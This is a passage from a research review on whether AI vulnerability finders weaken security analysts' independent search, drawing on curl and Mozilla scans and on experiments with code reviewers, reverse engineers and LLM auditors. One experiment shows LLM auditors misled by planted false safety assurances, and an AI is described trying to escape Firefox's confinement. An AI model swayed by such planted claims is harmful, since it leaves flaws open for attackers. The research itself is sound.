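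Further searching kept producing more. Stenberg (2026) reported nine vulnerabilities in curl's next release and 22 in the one after that, in October.

### Which flaws the tools miss

The misses in curl do not point to a kind of flaw that AI cannot find. Teams at AISLE and Microsoft that specialise in automated or AI-based security research reported three of the four in the table. Mozilla said in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had found no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and Mythos Preview cannot. This deserves weight because Mozilla has long experience of top researchers' work, but a model can find some examples of every category and still miss many others. Stenberg and Mozilla also agree that AI has so far found familiar kinds of error. On this evidence, an analyst cannot specialise in the kinds of flaw that the tool misses, because the misses are scattered.

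Some gaps are more predictable. Mozilla's scans concentrate on files and functions that people and automated signals select, so they may miss flaws elsewhere. Tools also have trouble distinguishing vulnerabilities from other strange behaviour. Three of the "confirmed" findings in the May scan of curl described behaviour that curl's documentation warned about. A tool could also make the opposite mistake and list a real vulnerability as an ordinary bug, or leave it out.

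Known misses are also a biased sample. People learn of a missed flaw only when somebody finds it later, and in curl's case the finder now nearly always uses AI. Flaws that all current AI tools tend to miss would therefore rarely appear in the records. Independent human search is one of the few ways to discover them, so if analysts got worse at it, the resulting harm would also be harder to see.

### AI agents compared with human reverse engineers

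*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine AI models and human analysts examine programs without the source code. The models worked on two challenges that 48 people had attempted in an earlier study. One program used a custom communication protocol and generated passwords from the time of day, and the other stored encrypted files but used a weak method to derive the key. Both humans and models could read the programs but not run them. Each model attempted each challenge five times, and another AI model graded the written answers on seven points of understanding.

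GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the top human group on both challenges, meaning that the researchers could rule out each agent being more than one point worse on average. One point out of seven is about 14% of the scale, so an agent could meet this standard and still understand slightly less. The earlier study ranked people by points per unit of time, so the top group may also have left out slow analysts who understood more. Matching fast, skilled people on this work is still a strong result, and the agents were much quicker.

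The humans followed the program's structure from one function to the next and kept returning to functions they had already read. The strongest agents jumped around the program, collected large amounts of code and rarely looked at any of it twice, which Doria and colleagues call "greedy fetching". These agents covered about as much of the program as the humans did.

This method depends on the model holding a lot of code in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs against a window of one million tokens (word fragments). Between 1.9% and 39.1% of the programs in each group were too large to fit, even after software had translated the machine code into a compact, readable form. Programs took up about twice as much space in the rawer form that analysts sometimes have to use.

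Agents may therefore miss more in large programs, particularly flaws that depend on how distant parts interact. The study did not test this, because both of its challenges were small. In Mozilla's results, however, an AI system did find a Firefox flaw that depended on unusual conditions in several distant parts of the browser, which is far too large to read at once.

Analysts and AI agents search code differently, which is a reason to keep people searching independently. An analyst who rereads a function after learning what the rest of the program does may notice a flaw that an agent missed. This benefit would shrink if analysts came to read only the code that the tool selected.

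### How the comparison with mammography changes

The mammography experiments suggest that analysts who use an AI vulnerability finder will catch fewer of the flaws it misses than they would have caught without it. Code audit differs from mammography in several ways that could make that loss larger or smaller, or change how much it matters.

#### Proof

An analyst can often run a test case and watch the program fail, whereas a radiologist who sees a mark cannot prove on the spot that it is cancer. Mozilla now requires a test case before it pays an outside researcher. Test cases should help analysts confirm a larger share of flagged flaws and waste less time on false ones. They help less when people disagree about what the program should do. A test case can show how curl behaves, but the maintainers still have to decide whether that behaviour is a vulnerability.

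No test case can prove that a module without findings is sound. Analysts who see one proven finding after another may come to trust the tool just as much when it reports nothing, although the proofs are evidence only about the flaws it reported. Proof therefore makes the tool more useful for the flaws it flags, but may also increase overreliance on it where it flags nothing.

#### Feedback

Most cancers that a reader misses surface within a year or two, and screening programmes can trace them back to the earlier mammogram. But a software flaw can stay hidden for 25 years, so an analyst may never learn that a module they skipped was vulnerable, and may have no reason to trust the tool less. Even in the mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, some readers did not notice that the software was missing far more cancers than usual. Slower feedback makes lasting overreliance more likely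 in code audit than in mammography.

Repeated scanning currently offsets this somewhat. Each new tool or model uncovers old flaws, and an organisation could check which of them its analysts had missed. This feedback would become scarcer if the tools stopped improving.

#### Time

A reader spends about half a minute on a mammogram, while a code audit takes days or longer. An analyst therefore has time to reconsider a doubtful passage or look up how a function should behave, which should reduce errors made in haste.

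A mammogram reader looks at every image, but few analysts can read every line of a codebase. curl has 176,000 lines of code. At a hypothetical 500 lines an hour, one person would take 352 hours, or almost nine working weeks, to read it once. Analysts therefore have to choose where to look, and a scan report that lists some areas as covered will probably influence them. They can miss a flaw because they never open the file, which is a larger failure than reading an image less carefully.

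Reviewing flagged flaws also takes time away from independent search. In May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on incoming reports. When curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, the maintainers returned to parts of the code they had been neglecting. An analyst with that workload could find fewer unflagged flaws without trusting the tool too much or losing any skill. Researchers who ignored workload could mistake this for overreliance.

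#### Asking the tool

Old CAD gave no reasons for its marks. An analyst can ask an AI vulnerability finder why it considers a function safe, or ask it to search again on a different assumption. In reviewing earlier research, Liu and Gao note that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A reported flaw often comes with a test case, which makes its explanation easy to check. To check an explanation of why 2,000 lines are safe, an analyst would have to do most of the audit. Asking questions should therefore help more with flagged flaws, and a fluent answer could make analysts less likely to search the code the AI didn't flag.

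#### Attackers

Attackers look for the flaws that defenders miss, a threat with no equivalent in cancer screening. This makes each remaining flaw more dangerous, though it does not change how many unflagged flaws an analyst will find.

Mozilla argues that attackers benefit when people can find flaws that machines cannot. An attacker needs only a few flaws and can spend months of skilled work finding one, while a defender has to protect the whole program. Happe and colleagues also expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, because attacks become cheaper. Fixing a flaw can also help attackers find others. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, many researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes, and attackers can do the same.

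Other defences limit the harm. Attackers usually need to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, because it confines the code that handles websites. In Mozilla's logs, the AI repeatedly tried to escape that confinement by one route and failed, because Mozilla had earlier changed the design to block it.

### The case that deskilling matters little

If tools become good enough, the flaws left for people may be too few for a loss of skill to matter much. Suppose that a tool flags 95% of the flaws in a program and the analyst confirms 95% of those. Without the tool, the analyst would find 70% of the flaws it flags and 50% of the others. The joint-sensitivity formula then gives:

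| | Share of all flaws found |
|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 69% |
| With the tool, analyst finds 50% of unflagged flaws | 92.75% |
| With the tool, analyst finds 30% of unflagged flaws | 91.75% |
| With the tool, analyst finds no unflagged flaws | 90.25% |

A fall from 50% to 30% subtracts one percentage point, while the tool adds more than 20. Raising the share of flagged flaws that the analyst confirms from 95% to just over 96% would make up the loss. On these figures, an employer with a limited training budget should spend it on teaching analysts to judge reports rather than to search by hand.

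Analysts could also run another scan instead of searching themselves. Mozilla found it easy to put a new model into its system, and each upgrade improved the results. Even before AI, skilled human search was scarce and slow, so most software received little of it. For that software, a tool that finds most flaws would be a large improvement, even if a few experts' skills declined.

This argument is correct if its figures are, but the 95% is an assumption. The same 20-point fall lowers joint sensitivity by four points if the tool flags 80% of flaws, and by ten if it flags 50%. The May scan of curl is a reason to doubt that a single run on heavily examined code finds close to 95% of flaws. Many scans with different tools might, and curl gets those, but a company's private code may be scanned only once.

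#### The flaws that remain

Joint sensitivity also makes the loss look small because it counts the flaws people find rather than the missed ones that attackers use. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, the tool flags 950, and the analyst confirms all 950. An analyst who finds half of the other 50 leaves 25 for attackers to use. One who finds 30% leaves 35, which is 40% more.

Some of those 35 may be too obscure for attackers to find either, especially attackers using the same tool. The greater concern is attackers who use a different tool or can spend months on one program.

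#### Working without the tool

The one-point figure applies only while the tool is running. If analysts have also lost skill on the flaws it normally flags, their detection rate falls much further when they lose access to it. Suppose their unaided rates fall from 70% to 50% on those flaws and from 50% to 30% on the others. Without the tool, they would find 49% of all flaws instead of 69%, a drop of 20 points.

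Access can fail for ordinary reasons. Stenberg signed a contract to use Mythos Preview and waited for weeks but never got access, so someone else ran the scan. But curl had already used three other AI tools, whose findings had led to between 200 and 300 fixes. An organisation that can switch between tools is unlikely to lose all of them at once, so this objection is strongest for those that depend on one supplier or have code they cannot send outside.

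#### Judging findings and fixes

Someone has to decide whether each finding is real and whether the proposed fix is safe. Anthropic's scanner suggested fixes for several of its 45 findings in curl. Accepting them all would have introduced a vulnerability. A few were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to analyse the problem and write the fix themselves.

Judging a fix probably draws on some of the same understanding as finding a flaw, though people may be able to keep one skill while losing the other. If the two decline together, the decline does more harm as tools improve. If a tool flags 95% of flaws and the analyst confirms 85% of those instead of 95%, the share of all flaws caught drops by 9.5 percentage points, far more than the drop from weaker independent search. Mozilla also raises the longer-term concern that AI-written software could become too complex for people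 to understand, and argues that critical software must stay understandable.

This is the most convincing of the three replies because it holds even if the tool finds nearly everything. It supports maintaining analysts' understanding of code, but not necessarily having them search for flaws by hand.

### Why a second AI may not be an independent check

An organisation could have a second AI tool search for flaws the first one missed. If each tool misses 20% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss 4%. If the second tool flags nothing beyond what the first flagged, together they will still miss 20%.

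Liu and Gao tested whether AI auditors accept such assurances. They had models judge whether functions were vulnerable and gave them notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were true, but others were false claims that a vulnerable function contained the safety check it lacked, or that a repaired function lacked the check it had. For example, a false assurance might be that line 12 checked a value, when it only returned an error code. The models could have exposed every false note by reading the function.

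One DeepSeek model detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The researchers later tested seven models, and four of them lost between 13 and 19 points. With false alarms, however, the DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions, up from 67% with true notes, apparently because an alarm led it to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

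Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved the models' verdicts towards its claim. Across the seven later models, assurances moved verdicts 16 percentage points further than alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). They had fixed this prediction before running those models, which makes the result more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards.

Taib and colleagues found a similar result with radiologists, who missed many of the cancers that the AI left unmarked but were not misled by its false marks. However, an unmarked image only lacks a warning, while these notes included an explicit claim that a check existed. An AI vulnerability finder may give the next reviewer either kind of signal, depending on whether its report describes the code as safe or just omits it.

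Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising wording raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points in early tests, but the gain did not reappear on new functions. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code first, and then judge the function with the refuted notes in view. This raised one model's detection under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

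All the models came from four Chinese developers, most ran without extended reasoning, and each was given a single function in isolation. A stronger agent that can run code might expose more of the false assurances. Until someone tests that, an organisation that wants an independent second opinion has good reason to withhold the first tool's conclusions from the second. Even then, two models may miss the same flaws because they were trained on similar code.

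## What experiments show about code reviewers and reverse engineers

No published experiment appears to have given security analysts an AI vulnerability finder's report and then scored them separately on the flaws the AI missed. Taib and colleagues did this for mammography and found that the detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 32 percentage points lower with the AI than without it. The closest evidence for security comes from one experiment on ordinary code review and another on reverse engineering.

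### Code reviewers who started from an AI's review

In code review, one developer reads another's code before a project accepts it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience review small programs. The researchers had seeded 48 issues across the 12 programs, which ranged from 75 to 528 lines.

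The researchers asked each developer for three reviews of different programs, one under each of these conditions:

- **Unaided:** the developer wrote the review from scratch.
- **ChatGPT review:** the developer started from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add others.
- **Complete review:** the developer started from a review that named every seeded issue. The researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatic.

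Some developers did not finish all three, so the researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, chosen so that each program appeared equally often in every condition.

| | Unaided | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
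| Share of seeded issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Total time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews included 42% of the seeded issues on average. Developers who started from those reviews finished with a median of 50% of the issues, the same as developers who had no help.

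Suppose there are 100 seeded issues and ChatGPT finds 42 of them. If reviewers keep all 42 and finish with 50, they have found only eight of the 58 that ChatGPT missed, or about 14%. Unaided reviewers found 50% of all the seeded issues. If the reviewers using ChatGPT had found half of the 58 it missed, they would have finished with 71.

In the notation for joint sensitivity, *c* is 0.42 and *u* is about 0.14. On this reading, ChatGPT's review helped reviewers catch some issues they would have missed but led them to miss about as many others. Tufano and colleagues similarly concluded that the supplied review had biased reviewers, so that they reported hardly any seeded issues beyond those it listed.

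### Harder issues or less searching

The 14% would show a loss only if unaided reviewers find more than 14% of the same issues. The 50% that unaided reviewers found is a share of all the seeded issues, including those ChatGPT named. If ChatGPT mostly named the obvious ones, unaided reviewers would have found less than 50% of the rest.

Tufano and colleagues do not report how often unaided reviewers found the issues that ChatGPT missed. Unaided reviewers found 50% of the issues overall, so if they found a share *a* of the 42% that ChatGPT named and a share *b* of the other 58%, then 0.42*a* + 0.58*b* must equal 0.50.

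| Unaided reviewers' rate on issues ChatGPT named (*a*) | Implied rate on issues it missed (*b*) | Loss when rate falls to 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 36 points |
| 70% | 36% | 22 points |
| 90% | 21% | 7 points |
| 100% | 14% | None |

The true loss could therefore be zero or larger than the 32 points in the mammography experiment. In the British CAD trial, unaided readers did about 43 points better on the cancers that CAD marked than on those it missed. If code review had the same gap, *a* would be about 75%, *b* about 32%, and the loss about 18 points. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether code issues resemble cancers in this respect.

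Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review added an average of 4.7 issues of their own, which suggests that they kept searching. Few of those can have been seeded issues, so either the remaining seeded issues were hard to find or the reviewers were looking in the wrong places.

The comparison is cleaner for developers who started from a complete review, which named every seeded issue. They added 5.6 other issues. Unaided reviewers found about two of the four seeded issues in an average program, so roughly 5.7 of the 7.7 issues they reported were others. Starting from a complete review therefore did not noticeably reduce how many further issues people reported. These further issues were often minor, however. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the seeded issues averaged 2.2, while the additional ones from unaided reviewers averaged 1.8. They did not rate the issues that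 developers added to the complete reviews, so those could have been less serious.

Tufano and colleagues published their data, so others may be able to calculate the missing split. The data on a Python stopwatch program would be especially useful. The program contained four seeded issues, but ChatGPT's review listed no issues, which makes that review the experiment's closest equivalent to a clean scan report on flawed code.

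### Other limits of the 14% figure

The calculation mixes a mean (42%) with a median (50%), and the two can differ considerably when the numbers are small. It also assumes that reviewers kept every seeded issue ChatGPT named, but they kept 89% of its points on average. If that rate also held for the seeded issues, reviewers would have kept about 37 of the 42 and found about 13 of the other 58, or 22%.

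Chance adds more uncertainty. In the researchers' model, which allows for the program, the type of issue and the reviewer's experience, the odds of finding a seeded issue were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.0 for the odds ratio. If unaided reviewers find 50% of the issues, reviewers with ChatGPT's help would find between roughly 33% and 66%. At the top of that range, they would have found about 42% of the issues that ChatGPT missed. The real range is probably wider, because the model doesn't account for differences between individual reviewers other than experience.

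Most of the issues were also not security flaws. About 34 of the 48 were problems that would make the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or comments that did not match what the program did. The rest were functional defects. In one case, the program converted numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16, and ChatGPT missed it. Current models are far better than GPT-4 at finding errors in code, so neither the 42% nor the 14% should be applied to today's vulnerability finders. The experiment is better evidence that a tool can identify many real issues without increasing the total that a reviewer finds.

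### Where and how long the reviewers looked

Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines between them, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews and 407 for those who started from complete reviews. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition, so the totals differed because reviewers who were given a review commented on more of the same lines as each other. In one number-conversion program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review raised three such issues.

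Tufano and colleagues concluded that reviewers focused on the places the supplied review pointed to. Some of the overlap between reviewers' comments is automatic, though, because reviewers who keep the same supplied comments will have comments on the same lines even if they read the whole program equally carefully. The researchers recorded which files people opened and how long they spent, but did not track eye movements as Taib and colleagues did.

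The overlap matters for teams whatever caused it, because a second reviewer, like a second AI tool, adds less when the first tends to miss the same issues. An organisation that gives all its reviewers the same AI report could lose some of the benefit of having several reviewers.

Other cues also affect what reviewers find. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. In another experiment, comments from earlier reviewers helped people find specific kinds of bug they would otherwise have missed. Directing reviewers' attention can therefore help, but the question for a vulnerability finder is whether reviewers still find bugs in the code it doesn't flag.

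Haste is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because reviews that started from a supplied review took somewhat longer than unaided ones, although the differences were not statistically significant. Reading and checking the supplied comments took time that reviewers could have spent searching. Reviewers were about equally confident in all three conditions, so those who started from ChatGPT's review apparently did not realize that it had missed more than half of the seeded issues.

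### Reverse engineers with an AI assistant

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 48 reverse engineers, whose work is closer to vulnerability research, for a total of 109 hours. Half described themselves as experts and had an average of six years' experience. The other half described themselves as novices and averaged two years. Doria and colleagues later compared these people's results with those of AI agents.

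Each participant worked on two programs of roughly 430 to 460 lines, one with an AI assistant and one without, and the researchers chose at random which program had the assistant. The assistant could summarise a function, suggest names for functions and variables, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions in a chat. Afterwards participants explained how an attacker could access a secret file, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

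The main measure was the score divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it (*p* = 0.03). Experts' rate did not change significantly. The researchers assigned the AI at random, so the result is good evidence that the AI caused the novices' gain.

With AI, novices no longer differed significantly from experts, but groups of 24 could differ noticeably without the difference reaching significance. The measure also divides score by time, so someone who scores 4 in 40 minutes has a higher rate (0.10 per minute) than someone who scores 6 in 80 minutes (0.075), although the second person understood more. For an analyst who has to find the last few flaws in a program, the score would matter more than the rate.

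The programs contained real weaknesses, such as a key that an attacker could guess from the time of day. Participants earned points for describing these weaknesses, but the published results combine those points with others, such as those for recognising a standard encryption algorithm, so readers cannot tell whether people found the weaknesses more or less often with AI. Outside researchers cannot calculate this themselves because Basque and colleagues keep the individual records private to protect the participants.

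### How the experts used their time

Although the average for experts did not change, Basque and colleagues found significant differences between experts with and without AI in the time they spent on six individual functions. Four of these implemented standard algorithms, and experts with AI worked through them more than twice as fast. The other two contained code specific to the program, and experts with AI took at least three times as long on them.

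This looks like the skill reallocation that van de Sande and colleagues proposed for colonoscopy. Spending longer on unusual code could help an analyst find flaws that a tool misses, but the extra time could also mean that the AI's explanations of that code were confusing. The experts' overall understanding did not improve, so the extra time had no clear benefit.

The pattern is almost the opposite of what Tufano and colleagues reported, possibly because the two groups received different kinds of help. The reverse engineers had to choose a function before the AI told them anything about it, while the code reviewers received a finished list of comments on particular lines. A vulnerability finder's report is more like the list, so it may draw attention to particular places in a way that an assistant does not. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of help, and the experiments also differed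 in task and participants.

### Who benefited from the assistant

Basque and colleagues also found that participants who named more functions and variables themselves, or added more of their own notes, tended to score higher. They found no such relationship for names and notes that the AI added. They suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to an idea of what the code does, and that an automatic name removes that step.

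If this is right, an assistant that does the labelling could weaken the understanding that analysts need to notice flaws. But analysts who already understand a program will find it easier to name its parts, which would produce the same correlation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning participants to have the AI label everything or nothing.

The ten participants with the highest rates asked the AI an average of 1.7 questions about each function, compared with 3.4 among the ten with the lowest. Nine of the top ten asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it. These habits may not explain the higher rates, though. Nine of the bottom ten were novices, compared with five of the top ten, and people who are struggling with a function will naturally return to it and ask again.

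### The find-vulnerability feature and invented overflows

Participants used the assistant's feature for finding vulnerabilities only 34 times in 1,517 interactions with the AI. Those who used the feature more tended to have lower understanding scores (correlation −0.35, *p* = 0.01).

The correlation does not establish Basque and colleagues' claim that asking the AI for vulnerabilities often resulted in worse performance. Participants chose when to use the feature, and someone who could not find a way into the program would have had more reason to try it. The feature was also used so rarely that a handful of people could account for the result.

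Three cases give more direct evidence that bad suggestions did harm. In each, the AI suggested a buffer overflow (an error in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory) that did not exist, and the participant reported it. The three participants saw these suggestions in three different functions. They spent at least 231% more time than average on those functions and still included the overflow in their explanations.

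These participants overrelied on the AI by accepting a false positive, rather than by missing a flaw it had not flagged. They did so in only three of the 48 AI-assisted explanations. Misunderstandings of any kind appeared in 20 of the 96 explanations, ten written with AI and ten without. The AI therefore did not raise the total number of mistakes, but it introduced a kind that nobody made without it.

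Participants could not run the program, so they had no quick way to disprove a claimed overflow. Current vulnerability finders often supply a test case, and invented flaws have become rare in reports to curl. The experiment used 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer agents that Doria and colleagues tested might help both experts and novices, and would probably invent fewer flaws. Users would also have better reason to trust these agents, and the 2024 experiment cannot show how carefully people check an assistant that is usually right.

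### Security decisions with and without AI

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave six security tasks to two groups of master's students, 11 who worked unaided and 10 who could use any language model. The tasks included recognising phishing messages, ranking passwords and choosing a response to a suspected break-in.

The students with AI did better on most of the easier tasks. 88% of them correctly said that one legitimate message was not phishing, compared with 18% of the unaided group. The AI group's advantage was less consistent on the hardest task, matching defences with threats. Several students in that group recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against attacks that it does little to stop.

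The students who used AI also gave more similar suggestions. When asked how to improve password security, 90% of them proposed password managers and 90% proposed a second login step. Only unaided students proposed logging in by fingerprint. Code reviewers who started from the same AI review showed a similar overlap. Here the common answers were good, so the AI group gave better advice overall, even if it considered fewer possibilities.

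These results provide little evidence about overreliance. The researchers did not record how good the AI's answers were, so it is unclear whether students who answered wrongly had followed the AI. They also do not describe assigning students to the groups at random, and the unaided group was more than four years older on average.

Pekaric and colleagues also highlight that students who scored higher on a questionnaire about resilience, or recovering from stress, performed much better with AI (a correlation of 0.86). But the ten students who used AI had nearly the same resilience scores, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30. The correlation therefore depends on differences of about one point between very few people, and is a poor basis for deciding who can safely use AI.

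### Patching with AI

Analysts also have to judge fixes, and a fix can pass ordinary tests while leaving the flaw in place. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan to test whether AI makes such "fake fixes" more common. Participants will have 30 minutes to repair a vulnerable program without being told what is wrong with it. Hidden tests will then try attacks that the visible tests do not cover.

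The paper describes a planned experiment with 60 freelance developers. The only results so far are from a pilot in which eight doctoral students submitted 16 repairs with AI and 16 without.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs that passed all functional and security tests | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Fake fixes | 0 | 2 |
| Mean time | 13.8 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The researchers expected more fake fixes with AI, but the pilot found fewer. The difference was not statistically significant, and the students used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The pilot therefore neither supports nor refutes the worry about AI-assisted patching. The full experiment will give participants one known vulnerable file at a time, so it will not test whether they overlook flaws elsewhere after reading a tool's report.

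Biolo and colleagues also describe an earlier study that observed 17 professional developers trying an AI tool for detecting and repairing vulnerabilities. Only 18% of its alerts and 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems. People will probably learn to distrust reports that poor, so experiments with such tools could underestimate overreliance on better ones.

In another experiment, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) found no significant difference in security between code that developers wrote with Google's Gemini and code written without it. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Writing secure code is a different task from finding flaws in existing code, so this result does not show that AI has no effect on how people search for flaws.

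### What security operations staff report

Security operations staff watch an organisation's networks for attacks and decide which alerts are real. They search activity records, not source code, but they also have to decide whether to accept an automated verdict. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 of these staff from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). All 25 had experience with language models.

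The researchers asked interviewees to rate five risks: hallucination, bias, declining model performance, data leaks and overreliance. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews. Participants feared above all that a wrong verdict would let a real attack through. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," where "ghosts" are the false alarms that have traditionally taken up much of this work.

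The participants mostly attributed overreliance to people and working conditions, including lack of expertise, time pressure, exhaustion and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One manager described a gradual process in which staff find that the AI works, skip one check because it is easier, and then keep skipping checks. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify the AI's output themselves.

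One analyst also expected skills to erode, comparing this to people forgetting how to read paper maps, and feared a generation that could not work without AI. Bainbridge had the same concern about later operators, but the analyst was making a prediction, and the study did not measure anyone's skill.

The interviews can help identify ways overreliance could develop, but they cannot show how common it is. The researchers supplied the list of risks, so the ranking does not show that participants would have thought of overreliance first on their own. The participants had also volunteered for a study about language models, and most worked in Europe.

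A majority wanted language models to err towards false alarms, with people making the final check. The models would then miss fewer attacks, but staff would have more alerts to check, adding to the time pressure they already blamed for overreliance. Staff might also examine cases without alerts even less, because, as with unmarked mammograms, the absence of an alert would become more reassuring.

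Usage records suggest that staff have been more cautious than these fears imply. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), 45 security operations analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions in ten months, or about seven per person per month. Most were for routine, low-risk tasks such as interpreting technical data and editing text. The records don't show whether analysts checked the answers, and people who consult a chatbot occasionally may behave differently once an AI system examines every alert.

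### Where independent researchers search

AI may also change which code people examine. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared the vulnerability reports that outside researchers sent to software vendors before and after the start of Project Glasswing, under which participating vendors search their own code with AI.

After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the participating vendors' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in it than researchers who had never worked on it, other things being equal. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on this code, that is about one fewer vulnerability per researcher every two years. They also found roughly 2.5 times as many flaws in software from other vendors outside China.

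The project may not have caused the whole decline. In early 2025 these researchers were reporting more vulnerabilities in the participating vendors' code than others, but their lead was already shrinking that year. Outsiders may also not have reported some flaws because the vendors had already found and fixed them.

The move to other vendors is not a sign of deskilling, since the researchers still found plenty of vulnerabilities, although some may have had AI help. They seem to have avoided competing with the AI by changing vendor rather than by looking for the kinds of flaw it finds less easily, because their reports of those rose no faster than their reports of other kinds. Code that an AI tool has searched may therefore receive less independent human attention even if every analyst is as skilled and careful as before.

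## Whether looking first without the tool protects independent search

If a tool's report draws analysts away from the code it does not flag, one remedy is to have them search before seeing the report. Tufano and colleagues suggested showing code reviewers the automated review last, but did not test this. The aim is for analysts to find as many unflagged flaws with the tool as without it (*u* = *b* in the joint-sensitivity formula). In the earlier example, where the tool flagged 80 of 100 flaws, this would raise the total found from 82 to 86. The experiments on searching first used medical images or simpler search tasks, and many participants were students.

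### Four ways to combine a person and a tool

| Arrangement | Steps | Person's time | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output from the start | The person searches with the tool's findings in view | One search, with the findings to check along the way | Flaws the tool missed, and false positives the person accepts |
| Output after a first answer | The person searches, records an answer, sees the findings and can revise | A full search, then a check of the findings | Correct findings the person dismisses, and flaws that both miss |
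| Output on request | The person searches, then chooses whether or where to consult the tool | Depends on how often they ask | Mistakes the person doesn't suspect and so never asks about |
| Two separate examinations | Two people, or a person and a tool, search without seeing each other's findings, and someone merges the results | Two searches, possibly at the same time, plus merging | Flaws that both miss, and disagreements settled wrongly |

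### Committing to an answer first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two arrangements in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years' experience. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording provisional answers, which they could then change.

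The eight participants who answered before seeing the AI's output later changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. Answering first made them more independent, but they would often have done better to follow the AI, which was right 94% of the time on its own. Participants who saw its output afterwards were right 90% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw it from the start.

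The researchers also looked separately at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, where the correct answer is most certain:

| | AI output from the start | AI output after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct answers where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| False findings accepted where the AI had flagged them | 41% | 36% |
| Real findings missed where the AI had not flagged them | 27% | 25% |

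The bottom row is the closest to an analyst missing flaws the tool did not flag. The two-point difference there is well within the margin of error, so committing first did not clearly protect independent search. The larger difference was in resisting false flags.

Radiologists who committed first took about as long as those who didn't, averaging about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. But those who committed first rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, against 4.2), which could make the procedure hard to enforce.

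Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested the same two arrangements on 20 people from a university participant pool who had never been trained to read mammograms. Under each arrangement, they judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which had a cancer pasted in. They missed 21% of the cancers when they answered before seeing the marks and 29% when the marks were there from the start. False alarm rates did not differ significantly.

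The benefit came mainly from images where the only mark was in the wrong place. When a mark was on the cancer, participants who answered first did slightly worse, missing 11% instead of 6%, and when there were no marks, the order made no significant difference. Kunar thought that participants shown a misplaced mark had probably trusted it and concluded that they had overlooked something. They only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where it was, so an answer of "cancer" prompted by a misplaced mark counted as a detection. Part of the improvement may therefore not reflect better searching.

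Kunar recommends that clinics make looking first the default. The lower total number of misses supports this, but the experiment does not show that looking first helps people find cancers the tool leaves unmarked.

### Why a first look can become a formality

Analysts who know that the tool's findings are coming have less reason to search hard. Suppose that a tool flags 80% of flaws, and that an extra hour of searching would turn up one more flaw on average. That hour adds one flaw to the total if the analyst is working alone, but only 0.2 if the tool's report is coming, because the report will usually include the flaw anyway. Skipping the hour saves time but loses the flaws that the report will not contain.

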